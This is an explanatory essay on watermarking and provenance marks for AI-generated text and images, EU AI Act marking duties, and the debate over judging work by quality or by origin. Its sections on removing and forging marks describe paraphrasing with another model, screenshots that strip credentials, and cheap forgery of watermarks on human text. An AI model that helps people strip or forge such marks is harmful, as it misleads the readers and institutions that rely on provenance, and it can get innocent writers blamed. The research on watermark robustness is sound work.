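Google did adopt a text watermark, SynthID-Text, and its Gemini chatbot was already using it when the method was published. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it in *Nature*. SynthID-Text also calculates its random numbers from a key and the last four tokens, but it picks the next word by a knockout tournament.

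In a small version with three rounds, the software draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times. Three functions each give every candidate a 0 or a 1. The software pairs the candidates at random, and the one with the higher score from the first function wins each of the four opening matches, with ties settled by chance. The second function's scores are used for the next two matches and the third's for the final. The winning word has usually scored well on all three functions, so a checker with the key can look for unusually high scores across the whole text. As in Aaronson's scheme, each word still wins with the probability the model gave it, averaged over the random numbers. The team generally used 30 rounds in its experiments.

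SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's watermark in text of the same length, particularly where the model had less choice. It slowed one model by 0.57%. To test whether users would notice, Google sent some Gemini requests to a marked model and others to an unmarked one, then compared ratings over about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 percentage points and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is a crude measure, because few people rate a chatbot's answers. But in a separate test, people who compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side also saw no difference in quality.

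The watermark's one drawback is that it makes a model's answers to the same request less varied, because the same preceding words lead to the same random numbers. Google released the code in October 2024 (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024), so other companies can use the method with their own keys.

### Text with few choices

GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99% as the next word after "The ball rolls down the". If "hill" has a probability of 99% and one other word has the remaining 1%, Aaronson's rule gives an average score of about 1.05, barely above the average of 1 for unmarked text. A text made up entirely of words this predictable would need about 21,000 words to stand out as clearly as the 200 words in the table.

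A model has little choice of words when it states a fact. If a sentence about Isaac Newton has reached "Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", and a watermark that changed it would introduce an error. Code is similar, since a program may break if one name differs by a letter, but the comments that programmers write to explain their code can still carry the watermark.

Proofreading also leaves the model few choices. If a writer asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to correct only grammar and punctuation, nearly every word of the result is her own, and there may be too few corrections for a mark to be detectable. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* nevertheless warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up their own drafts could end up with marked press releases. Whether they do depends on how much they let Claude change. Correcting six commas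 will probably leave no detectable mark, but restructuring a draft for clarity may well leave one. A translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word, so the woman who wrote her essay in Portuguese would have a marked essay in English.

Post-training, which gives chatbots the recognisable style that ordinary detectors rely on, may also weaken watermarks. Dathathri and colleagues note that training on human feedback can lower a model's entropy, and that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word. This may leave fewer word choices in which to embed a watermark. Watermarking and ordinary detection fail in different cases, so an institution with access to both has good reason to use both.

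### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers that serve the European market to put a machine-readable mark on content their systems generate or manipulate (Kovalchuk, 2026, *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*). People and organisations that use these systems have separate duties, such as disclosing deepfakes and, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

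According to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026), the transition period comes from a later regulation, the Digital Omnibus, which gave providers four extra months for systems already on the market. That period ended on 2 December. A provider that fails to comply now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

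The Act requires technical solutions for marking content to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", a standard quoted in the United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*. A Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet it. The Code exempts texts under 200 tokens from watermarking, which is sensible because short texts contain little evidence. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section for providers.

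A legal duty makes it harder for users to avoid a watermark by switching companies, the risk OpenAI's survey revealed. But the companies don't all mark the same kinds of content. Google marks text, images, audio and video. When Anthropic announced its text watermark in August, OpenAI was marking mainly images and audio.

Open-weight models are harder to bring into the system, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computer. Aaronson's watermark and Google's both work in the software that picks each word, not in the model itself, so someone who runs the model can leave the watermark out. In 2023 Aaronson knew of no way to build a watermark into a model's weights that couldn't be removed without retraining the model. Dathathri and colleagues say that watermarks are difficult to enforce on open models. A law can require a company such as Mistral to mark what its own chatbot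 writes, but it can do little to make a student mark text from a model running on their own laptop.

### Claude's watermark and who can read it

Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that it would mark text from new Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text. The company applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit marking to one region. It says the mark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation.

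Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models covered. The list now includes many models released before August, some as old as Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

Most readers can't check for the mark. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to eligible regulators, law enforcement bodies, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses that have to check their own Claude output can also use it. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reported in late November that most people still had no way to test a text. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". A provider can comply fully with the law while someone who receives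 a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

On AXRP, Aaronson gave two good reasons for keeping the key secret. If everyone had it, a cheat could keep changing a text until the checker stopped flagging it, and someone could write something vile and mark it to make it look like the model's work. But secrecy forces outsiders to trust the company. If police ask whether its model wrote a terrorist's letter, they can't verify the answer. Aaronson wanted a scheme in which anyone could check for a mark but only the company could add one, and at the time he didn't know how to build it.

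The restrictions also create an imbalance between the accuser and the accused. A university can apply to use Anthropic's detector, but individual students aren't among the eligible applicants. If the university says a student's essay carries Claude's mark, she can't run the test herself. A fair procedure would at least give her the score, the length of text tested and the false positive rate at the threshold used.

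### Watermarks and credentials for images

Companies combine two kinds of mark for pictures, one of which is a watermark in the pixels. SynthID for images makes small changes across a finished picture that people can't see but Google's software can read. Google also marks pictures that people have edited with its AI tools. This could help with cases like the two erased vehicles, since the editing tool's watermark would be there even if the empty space didn't look suspicious.

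The public can check images much more easily than text. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, surveyed the tools available in the summer of 2026. Anyone can give Gemini an image or video and ask whether it was made with AI. OpenAI has adopted SynthID watermarks and offers a public checker for images and audio. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's owner ByteDance has a checker for its apps.

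Heavy compression or strong filters can hide a SynthID watermark, and the EBU's reviewers found that SynthID failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. In July, Reuters found that Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own images after cropping, which people often do before sharing a picture.

Content Credentials, the other kind, follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software that makes or edits a picture attaches a note to the file recording that it did so, and signs the note with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the checker doesn't have to be secret. Claude attaches such a note to the image files it makes, and Anthropic offers a free tool to read it.

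A credential can hold more detail than a watermark, but it is much easier to lose. It is stored in the file alongside the pixels, so a screenshot, which copies only what is on the screen, leaves it out. Converting the picture to another format or saving it again can also remove it. Most people who remove a credential this way don't know it was there, and anyone who does know can strip it out with free software. This is why companies use both marks. The watermark may survive a screenshot, and anyone can verify the credential if it is still there.

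### What a mark shows, and what a missing one shows

A checker learns very little from finding no mark. A person may have written the text, but it may also have come from an unmarked model, been too short to carry a readable mark, or lost its mark in editing. Suppose 500 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and 60% of those carry a readable mark. A checker with every company's key would find those 300. Of the 700 essays left, 200 (29%) would still be AI-written.

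But nobody has every company's key. Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from Gemini because the two companies use different keys, even though both use versions of SynthID-Text. EBU Spotlight found the same limit in the image checkers run by Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok. A news editor who wants to rule out all four has to upload the picture to each checker, and that still doesn't rule out other generators.

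Finding a mark in a long text is strong evidence that a particular company's model chose many of the words. But Anthropic says the mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, so a student whose university allows language polishing could submit a marked essay without breaking any rule. The mark also doesn't show who had the ideas or whether they are right.

### Removing and forging marks

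Aaronson said from the start that his watermark would survive a few inserted words or rearranged sentences but not a paraphrase by another AI. Each score depends on only five neighbouring words, so a small edit spoils only a few scores, while a full rewrite spoils almost all of them.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that this weakness isn't limited to one scheme. The paper calls a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content clearly worse, and weak if it resists only certain kinds of change. Strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker can judge whether a text or picture is still good and has some way of making small changes that often keep it good. The attacker doesn't need the key or a model as capable as the one that produced the content.

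Most requests have a huge number of good answers. Only a small share of these can carry the watermark, because otherwise the checker would flag a lot of innocent writing, so plenty of equally good answers are unmarked. They needn't mean the same thing as the original, since a cheating student only wants an essay that would get the same grade. The argument doesn't apply to a request with a single correct answer, but a watermark can't work there either, because it needs several possible answers to choose from.

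Zhang and colleagues tested the result on three text watermarks. Before the test, marked texts scored 3.5 to 8.2 standard deviations above unmarked ones. Afterwards they scored 0.7 to 1.6 above, too low to meet the usual standard of evidence. GPT-4 compared the texts from before and after, and preferred the originals only slightly. The team expects the two assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve.

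Supporters of marking can accept all this and still want watermarks. Zhang and colleagues say that even weak watermarks can keep AI text out of training data and make cheating or propaganda harder. Many people paste chatbot text without changing it, and a watermark would catch them with a known error rate. Anthropic adds that if someone has replaced every word, it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but text rewritten by another model is still AI-generated.

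Besides removing a watermark to hide AI use, people can forge one, which could get an innocent writer blamed. UNU describes work presented in 2024 by researchers at ETH Zurich, who put false watermarks on human-written text. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, for under $50, against schemes that experts had considered secure. Claude didn't have a watermark until two years later, so these figures may not apply to it. But the tiny false positive rates in the table cover only accidental matches, so an institution should ask who else handled a text before treating a watermark as proof.

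### Proving that a person made it

If AI companies can't mark everything, people could document their own work. Camera makers already use the C2PA standard to record where an image came from. A camera that signs photographs as it takes them gives the photographer evidence that no detector can supply. This would help with real pictures that people dismiss as fake, such as the war photographs that some detection tools flagged.

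The signature authenticates the file but not the scene it shows, so a camera will sign a photograph of an AI image on a screen. A screenshot removes the credential, so the photographer has to keep the original file and be ready to produce it. Many honest photographs will have no signature because the camera was too old to add one or a website removed the signature, so treating unsigned pictures as fake would repeat the mistake of treating unmarked text as human.

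The equivalent for writing is a history of the draft. A word processor or a separate logging tool can record when each passage appeared, whether the writer typed or pasted it, and how she revised it. Dycke and colleagues used such logs to establish who had written each part of their 362 texts. A history that includes the writer's exchanges with a model can therefore distinguish writing from heavy editing, which a watermark can't do. Aaronson similarly suggested using a permanent link to the original conversation on the AI company's site to prove that a model wrote a text.

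A cheat can fake a draft history by retyping a chatbot's essay slowly, with a few pauses and corrections. This takes more effort than pasting, and a teacher can still ask about the changes. An honest writer's history may also show few changes, because she drafts on paper or writes quickly in one sitting. The larger problem is that she has to record herself writing in case somebody doubts her later, as some of the students Goedecke knows already do. A school that wants histories should say so before the assignment begins, since students can't produce a real one afterwards.

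## The case for judging work by its quality alone

Supporters of the merit view think readers should care less about who or what made a work. A reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge admired an essay by a writer called Fyodor, then learned that he had used AI to write it. The reader wanted to hate the essay but couldn't, and concluded that whether a work is slop or good is "independent of production."

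### Three versions of the merit view

In the strong version of the merit view, origin never affects what a work is worth. *The Human-Origin Fallacy*, an essay about intellectual work, takes this position, arguing that a good idea from a machine is worth as much as the same idea from a person.

The practical argument is that origin may matter, but rules shouldn't depend on it because nobody can establish it reliably. The reader who wrote to deBoer about witch hunts had come to this view. *If It's Good Writing, So What if They Used AI?*, a post on the University of Wisconsin law blog WisBlawg, puts it more bluntly, "Bans don't work, and detectors don't work."

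In the quality-first version of this argument, readers should judge quality first and ask about origin only when they can state a reason. Sam Rogers defends this position in Signals & Subtractions' *Writing Quality After AI*, which he wrote after Substack began showing readers Pangram's AI-detection estimates. He calls provenance and quality "two different variables". A reader can learn from a piece's provenance how much labour went into it or who answers for it, but not whether it is any good.

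| Version | Claim | Main objection | Objection that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Origin never affects worth | People value memoirs and some other works partly for their source | Detectors are improving |
| Practical | Nobody can establish origin well enough to base rules on it | Detectors, watermarks and draft records are improving | People value memoirs partly for their source |
| Quality-first | Judge quality first, and ask about origin only for a stated reason | Judging quality takes too long when there is a lot to judge | Both of the above |

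If a model invented a memoir about surviving three days under an avalanche, the strong version implies that the invention takes nothing away from the book as long as the writing is good. Few people would accept this. Even Welty, who argues in *On the death of the author and the birth of the detector* that hostility to AI writing is prejudice, grants that authorship matters for memoirs, for pay and credit, and for legal responsibility. He treats these as questions of ethics, not of meaning, a distinction he credits to the philosopher Michel Foucault. But a reader who learns that the events never happened will probably think less of the book as well as of its author. The quality-first version handles this case easily, since a publisher who sells a book as true has an obvious reason to ask how it was written.

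The practical case for judging work by its quality alone has weakened as detectors have improved. An editor who wants to refuse text pasted straight from a chatbot can now enforce that rule fairly well. The practical case is still persuasive when a model has polished a person's draft or someone has used a humanizer to disguise AI text.

Some people who say that only the writing matters still consider where it came from. The WisBlawg post endorses an essay by Abi Awomosu, who tells writers to work out what they know and have observed before they open a chatbot. That may be good advice, but it concerns how a writer works, and a reader with only the finished text can't always tell whether the writer followed it.

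### Where an argument came from

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a claim by its origin instead of its content. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives a well-known example. Nazi Germany passed the first public smoking ban, and tobacco companies later used this history to argue against bans elsewhere, though it has no bearing on whether smoke harms people.

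As Klement explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), the belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is on the mat, whoever holds the belief and whatever caused it. An argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true. Soundness doesn't depend on who makes the argument, so an argument from a chatbot is as sound as the same argument from a professor.

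Klement adds that origin can still be good evidence. Someone with normal eyesight who saw the cat from a few feet away in daylight is very probably right, because beliefs formed that way are almost always true. Arguing that a belief is false because its source is bad is much harder. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers questions at random, gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right. Learning that a belief came from one removes a reason to hold the belief but doesn't show that it is false. That would require a source that is wrong more often than right.

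The same applies to AI text. In the newspaper study described earlier, fact-checkers found false claims far more often in articles labelled AI-generated than in those labelled human. An editor who knew only the labels would have good reason to check the AI articles first, but not to call any one of them false, since the checkers found nothing wrong with 59 of the 100 they examined.

The argument from soundness is also less useful when a reader can't check the premises. If an article reports that three nurses described conditions on a ward, its conclusion depends on someone having spoken to them. The reader can't determine by logic whether that happened, so she has to rely on the reporter or the newspaper.

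*The Human-Origin Fallacy* compares intellectual work to a bridge, which people judge by whether it stands, and to parts from a computer-controlled lathe, which customers buy for their precision. The lathe is a fair comparison for anything a customer can measure. The bridge gives less support to the claim that work should be judged by quality alone, because engineers check the design before the bridge opens and somebody takes responsibility for it. A company could treat an AI-written report the same way, but it would then be asking how the report was made and who is responsible for it.

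### Wimsatt, Beardsley and Barthes

The genetic fallacy concerns truth, and a poem isn't true or false in the way that advice about tomatoes is, so supporters of the merit view turn to literary theory for creative work. In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), the American critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that a poet's intention is not a standard for judging a poem. If the poet succeeded, readers can see from the poem what he was trying to do, and if he failed, the poem is poor evidence of what he meant and the critic has to look elsewhere. "Judging a poem is like judging a pudding or a machine," they wrote, since all a reader can demand is that it work. According to Literariness' *Key Theories of Wimsatt and Beardsley* (2018), they wanted critics to stop praising "sincerity" and "authenticity" and to discuss a poem's unity and function instead.

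The French critic Roland Barthes went further in "The Death of the Author" (1967). He argued that a text is a web of quotations from the surrounding culture, that no author controls it, and that readers give it its meaning. Welty quotes Barthes's line that "a text's unity lies not in its origin but in its destination", and concludes that it makes no difference to interpretation whether the author was a person, a model or both.

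That is a reasonable extension, though neither essay was about machines. Wimsatt and Beardsley assumed that a mind had designed the poem, and denied only that its intentions were the standard for judging the result. If a poem gets no credit for good intentions, it presumably shouldn't be marked down for having been written without any. But this argument applies only to the poem's success as a poem. Someone may also read poetry to learn how another person sees the world, and the theory is no objection to that.

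The two theories also conflict. In *The Affective Fallacy*, Wimsatt and Beardsley rejected judging a poem by its effect on readers, which they called "a confusion between the poem and its results". Barthes held that readers determine what a text means. If he was right, nobody can fault a reader for letting a poem's authorship change what it means to her. If Wimsatt and Beardsley were right, a vote among readers can't establish which of two poems is better, even when the readers don't know who wrote them. Supporters of the merit view often cite such votes, so they can't rely on both theories.

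### Faults that people also commit

Much of what people dislike about AI writing would be bad in any writing. Before chatbots, content farms paid people small sums to write articles in bulk for search engines, and many of those articles were padded or wrong. WisBlawg remarks that AI slop "looks an awful lot like plain-old lazy research and bad writing". On this argument, a rule against invented sources or padding deals with the harm directly, whether a person or an AI produced the text.

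Suppose an editor received the 200 newspaper articles that the researchers fact-checked. If she rejected the 100 labelled AI-generated, she would avoid 41 with false claims, but she would also lose 59 that seemed sound and publish 5 with false claims that were labelled human. If she checked every article as thoroughly as the researchers did, she would catch all 46 with false claims and keep the other 154. But checking 200 articles takes far longer than running a detector on them, and the gap widens as AI text gets cheaper to produce.

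Some complaints about AI content aren't about quality. The writer Ben Congdon calls AI content slop if someone passes it off as human, "regardless of quality". Welty takes that phrase as an admission of prejudice. But Congdon's definition also requires deception, and a reader can resent being deceived even by a very good essay. Judging the essay only by its accuracy and craft would ignore the deception.

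### Honest disclosure and mixed work

Under rules about origin, a writer who admits to using AI may lose a publication or a mark, while one who hides it may lose nothing. Hardly any writers of the flagged newspaper articles had disclosed using AI. Detectors can make this worse, since they may flag writing honestly polished with AI and miss AI text reworked to seem human. Readers also often mark down work labeled as AI, although *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect in short fiction.

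The same problem arises wherever a rule relies on people to report on themselves. Journals ask researchers to name their funders, even though a dishonest researcher gains by leaving one out. The usual remedy is to keep asking, but to make honesty easy and lying risky. Springer Nature Communities' *Why "100% AI-Generated" Is a Verdict, Not a Fact* warns that a blanket ban would drive AI use underground, and recommends a similar approach for journals. It describes a scheme by Gino D'Oca, the editor-in-chief of *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, that allows AI translation and polishing, requires disclosure and human checking when AI helps with analysis, and forbids passing off a model's hypotheses or conclusions as one's own.

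Another argument is that most work is now a mixture, so asking whether AI made it no longer makes sense. Rogers describes how he wrote his own essay. He dictated passages, had one AI service do research in the same style, had Claude make changes and edited the result extensively by hand. ChatGPT then rewrote the whole draft and made it about 50% longer. He restructured it again, and an AI tool cut about 20% in a final pass. Neither "human" nor "AI" describes the result well. Welty and *The Human-Origin Fallacy* also disclose AI help, and dismissing their arguments for that reason would be an example of the genetic fallacy.

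Such mixtures are more common in some kinds of writing than in others. More than half of the applicants in the admissions study sent at least one essay that a detector classed as mostly AI-written. beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reports an analysis by the news site Semafor of 310 guest columns published over one month in the *Wall Street Journal*, *Washington Post* and *New York Times*. Pangram labelled 10 of them at least 80% AI and another 40 partly AI. It found no AI text in the other 260, or 84%. Some of those columnists may have used a chatbot for research or an outline, which a detector can't see, but the claim that "most work is now mixed" is too strong for these opinion pages.

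Welty argues that there is no principled place to draw a line between a spellchecker, a thesaurus, a human editor and a chatbot. He is right that any exact line would be somewhat arbitrary. But a corrected comma is clearly different from an essay written from a one-line request, and an institution can treat them differently without a perfect rule for the cases in between.

The Springer Nature Communities post suggests better questions for mixed academic work. Who introduced the new ideas? Did the author understand the model's output well enough to check and overrule it? Can a named person answer for every claim? A researcher who has a model translate her own paper and then checks each sentence passes all three. These questions suit the quality-first version, but they don't help the strong version, because the first is about where the ideas came from.

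### What quality means in practice

The usual criteria for informational work are accuracy, sources a reader can check, usefulness and new information. A good reply to the woman with the yellowing tomato leaves would identify a cause that fits her plant, point to a source she can open, tell her what to do, and ideally mention something the other replies had missed.

Rogers thinks people can measure much of this. An instruction is good if readers can carry out the task afterwards, and an explanation is good if readers draw the right conclusions from it. For a report, he would ask whether a reader can trace each claim to a source and whether the author is open about uncertainty. He doesn't want to combine the results into one score, because a text can be accurate but incomprehensible, or memorable but false. He prefers a list of specific findings that the author can dispute, such as an unsupported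 claim or a term that changes meaning halfway through.

He suggests that AI models could do some of this checking, but he admits a problem. A friend of his gave ChatGPT and Claude a real Monet, told them it was AI-generated, and asked how close it came to a real one. Both called it soulless. If models share people's bias against AI work, automated quality checks could reintroduce origin as a criterion without anyone noticing.

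For creative work, the criteria are originality, craft and effect on the reader, and people disagree much more about how to apply them. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had trained writers and general readers compare unlabelled passages by people and models and explain their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often preferred the passage that was easier to follow. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the meaning. A magazine that judges stories purely on quality still has to decide whose idea of quality to use.

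### Blind comparisons of prose

Blind evaluations, in which readers judge a work without being told who or what made it, suggest that AI writing isn't always worse than human writing. If it were, judging work by quality alone would lead to much the same choices as banning AI.

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers affiliated with leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, the writers worked from 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same material. For 30 living authors, the team also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete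 works, leaving out the original passages that the writers and models were imitating.

Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the original passage and chose the version closer to the author's style. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

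| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Ordinary models, match to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, match to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The paper gives percentages for the fine-tuned model, and those for the ordinary models can be calculated from its odds ratios. The odds ratios can make a preference look stronger than it was. For style, the trained writers chose the fine-tuned model's passage about three times as often as the human one, but the odds ratio was 8.16.

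With ordinary models, trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers slightly preferred the AI ones. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI ones. General readers hardly agreed with one another about individual pairs, scoring 0.08 to 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Trained writers scored 0.41 to 0.67. The 70% is therefore an average over very different tastes and a poor guide to which passage any one person would like.

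The task also favoured the models in some ways. The human writers were imitating another author, which most novelists don't do. Both sides received a detailed plan based on a passage by a celebrated author, and the fine-tuned model had been trained on everything that author had published. A model that can write a good page under these conditions may still be unable to plan a novel or find something worth writing about. Chakrabarty and colleagues say the models they tested couldn't sustain a long narrative without human help, though newer models may do better.

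Fine-tuning also made the passages harder to detect. Pangram flagged 97% of the ordinary AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. This supports the practical case for judging work by quality, because the AI prose that readers liked best was also the hardest to detect.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon report somewhat different figures for the trained writers, which may be because the two papers count votes differently. In their paper, the writers preferred human work to that of ordinary models in 82.7% of cases, but preferred the fine-tuned model's work to human work in 62%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which passages were AI-generated. Many lost confidence in their own taste, and some decided that the purpose of writing lay more in process and intention than in the finished prose. A supporter of the merit view could fairly ask why process became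 so important only after the AI had won the comparison. The writers could reply that they had always valued process but had no need to say so when everything they read was written by a person, as it was until recently.

The *New York Times* ran a much larger but cruder test in 2026. More than 86,000 readers compared short human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. According to the quiz's introduction, which appears in Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer*, the newspaper asked a model to choose a strong piece of existing writing and then write its own version, so a person had supplied the subject and most of the ideas for both passages. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read calls the quiz "a deeply defective experiment" but doubts that a better one would have come out very differently.

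### Judges who guess

People still guess who made a work when the label is hidden. Read thinks many blind tests measure these guesses. In his view, readers decide from the style which passage is human, then choose it because they want to prefer human writing. If so, a vote for an AI passage may only mean that the reader thought a person wrote it.

In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 made with AI, and asked readers which were which. He had left out AI pictures with obvious defects such as malformed hands. The median score was 60%, and the two pictures readers liked most were both AI-made. The same year, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested poems by writers such as Shakespeare and Dickinson against imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Participants identified the source correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the AI poems higher.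 Porter and Machery suggested that non-experts found the AI poems easier to understand and mistook the difficult human poems for nonsense generated by AI.

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalyses both sets of data. In the art test, 9,152 people named a favourite picture and judged whether it was human-made. They called their own favourite human 76.6% of the time, while other people called the same pictures human 54.6% of the time. The difference was 22.1 percentage points after adjustment for how human each picture looked to everyone and how readily each person answered "human". It appeared for all 50 pictures and was about the same for AI-made and human-made favourites.

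The link has two plausible explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, as Read suggests, or they may enjoy it first and then assume that only a person could have made something so good. If the first explanation is right, the link should be strongest among people who dislike AI art, and it was, at 24.8 points among those with the lowest opinion of it and 16.6 among those with the highest. But 16.6 points is still a lot, which suggests that the second explanation is also partly right. In the poetry experiment, people rated each poem before saying who had written it, and each extra point on a seven-point scale made them 11.5 percentage points more likely to answer "human". That order doesn't rule out the first explanation, because people knew from the consent form that the study was about authorship and could have been guessing from the first line.

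The art test still gives supporters of the merit view some evidence. Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those believed that a person had made it. Their dislike of AI art can't have come entirely from how it looks. An opponent could answer that they might have chosen differently if they had known AI made the pictures. We can't tell from the test who is right, because nobody asked them again after revealing the answers.

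Guessing at a text's origin also makes taste unstable. Read points out that social media readers already treat dashes and certain contrasts as signs of AI, though both were ordinary in good prose a few years ago. If people keep preferring whatever seems human, they may come to favour clumsier writing, and the results of a blind test this year may not hold next year.

### Sameness across many works

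Comparing two passages can't show whether one of them resembles a thousand others. Suppose 200 people each ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time, and most of them get a good line about a river. Each person may be pleased, and in a blind test each line might beat the one that person would have written. But an editor who received all 200 would soon tire of seeing the same metaphor.

This is close to what models do. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. The researchers were testing the claim, from an influential 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, that models are converging on the same ideas. They don't dispute the river result, but they found the wider evidence weak. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried,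 and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. More importantly, the earlier paper had no human answers for comparison, and people have long compared time to a river.

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compares 102 people with a range of models on three standard creativity tests. One test is to think of unusual uses for an everyday object such as a fork or a hammer. The researchers chose tests with short, simple answers so that a shared prose style wouldn't make the models look more alike than they were. They turned each set of answers into an embedding and measured the distance between every pair, much as EditLens does with a draft and its edited version. The models were individually at least as original as the people, but their answers were much more alike than the people's, even when the comparison included only one model from each company. Telling the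 models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than the people's.

Longer fiction shows a similar pattern. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) used a model to work out a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write their own stories from the same prompts. It scored all the stories on 304 features, mostly about plot, characters and structure. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of the AI stories and 52% of the human ones, and 79% of the AI stories had no subplot, compared with 57% of the human ones. Even the two most different models were closer to each other, on average, than any model was to the human writers.

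The study found that the human story was the rarest of the six versions for 57.8% of prompts, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. This figure needs some caution because the team measured rarity by the distance to the most similar stories in the whole collection, five-sixths of which was AI-written. A human story would have fewer close neighbours for that reason alone. A fairer measure is the distance from the average of a story's own group, and by that measure the human stories were about a fifth more spread out than a typical model's. The human stories also came from published anthologies, whose editors had presumably turned down many duller ones, while the models' stories were not selected.

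People who write with AI help can end up sounding alike too. Wenger and Kenett describe a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who used GPT-4 produced more creative stories than those who worked alone, but their stories were more alike. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites evidence that each text added to a collection of AI writing contributes less new content than one added to a collection of human writing, even when the prompts ask for variety. It is uncertain how strong this effect is in everyday use. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users.

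Sameness is a serious objection to judging works one at a time, but it isn't a reason to ask who made them. Originality is one of the merit view's criteria, and it depends on what else exists. A magazine editor can compare 50 submissions, notice that 30 of them end with a narrator explaining what grief has taught her, and take the best one or two without knowing who wrote any of them. Repetition may not matter in informational work, since 200 gardeners lose nothing by getting the same correct remedy. Someone who reads a single story online can judge its sentences but will find its originality harder to judge, because she can't see the thousands of similar stories that other people got from the same model.

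## The case that origin is part of what is being judged

Supporters of the origin view argue that a reader who admires a story is judging more than its words. She may have taken it for a widow's account of her first year alone, or for something a novelist had struggled with for months. If she then learns that a model wrote it, they say, she was mistaken about the work itself and has reason to reconsider. On the merit view, she has no reason to change her mind, because the words are the same.

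### Someone who knows and can answer for it

People learn most of what they know from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. Readers of the article about the three nurses rely on a reporter who has been to the ward and could lose his job for making things up. If a model had produced the same article from a one-line request, the article would be based on no interviews, and the model would face no such penalty for fabrication.

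Academic publishers already apply part of this argument. Most of them follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work, according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. The post discusses a paper on a well-known geometry question, the Erdős unit distance problem, that lists only "OpenAI" as its author. An earlier post had mentioned the employees who prompted the model and checked the proof, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company deserved the credit. A company can correct or withdraw a paper, but a mathematician who gets stuck on the proof needs a person who understands it.

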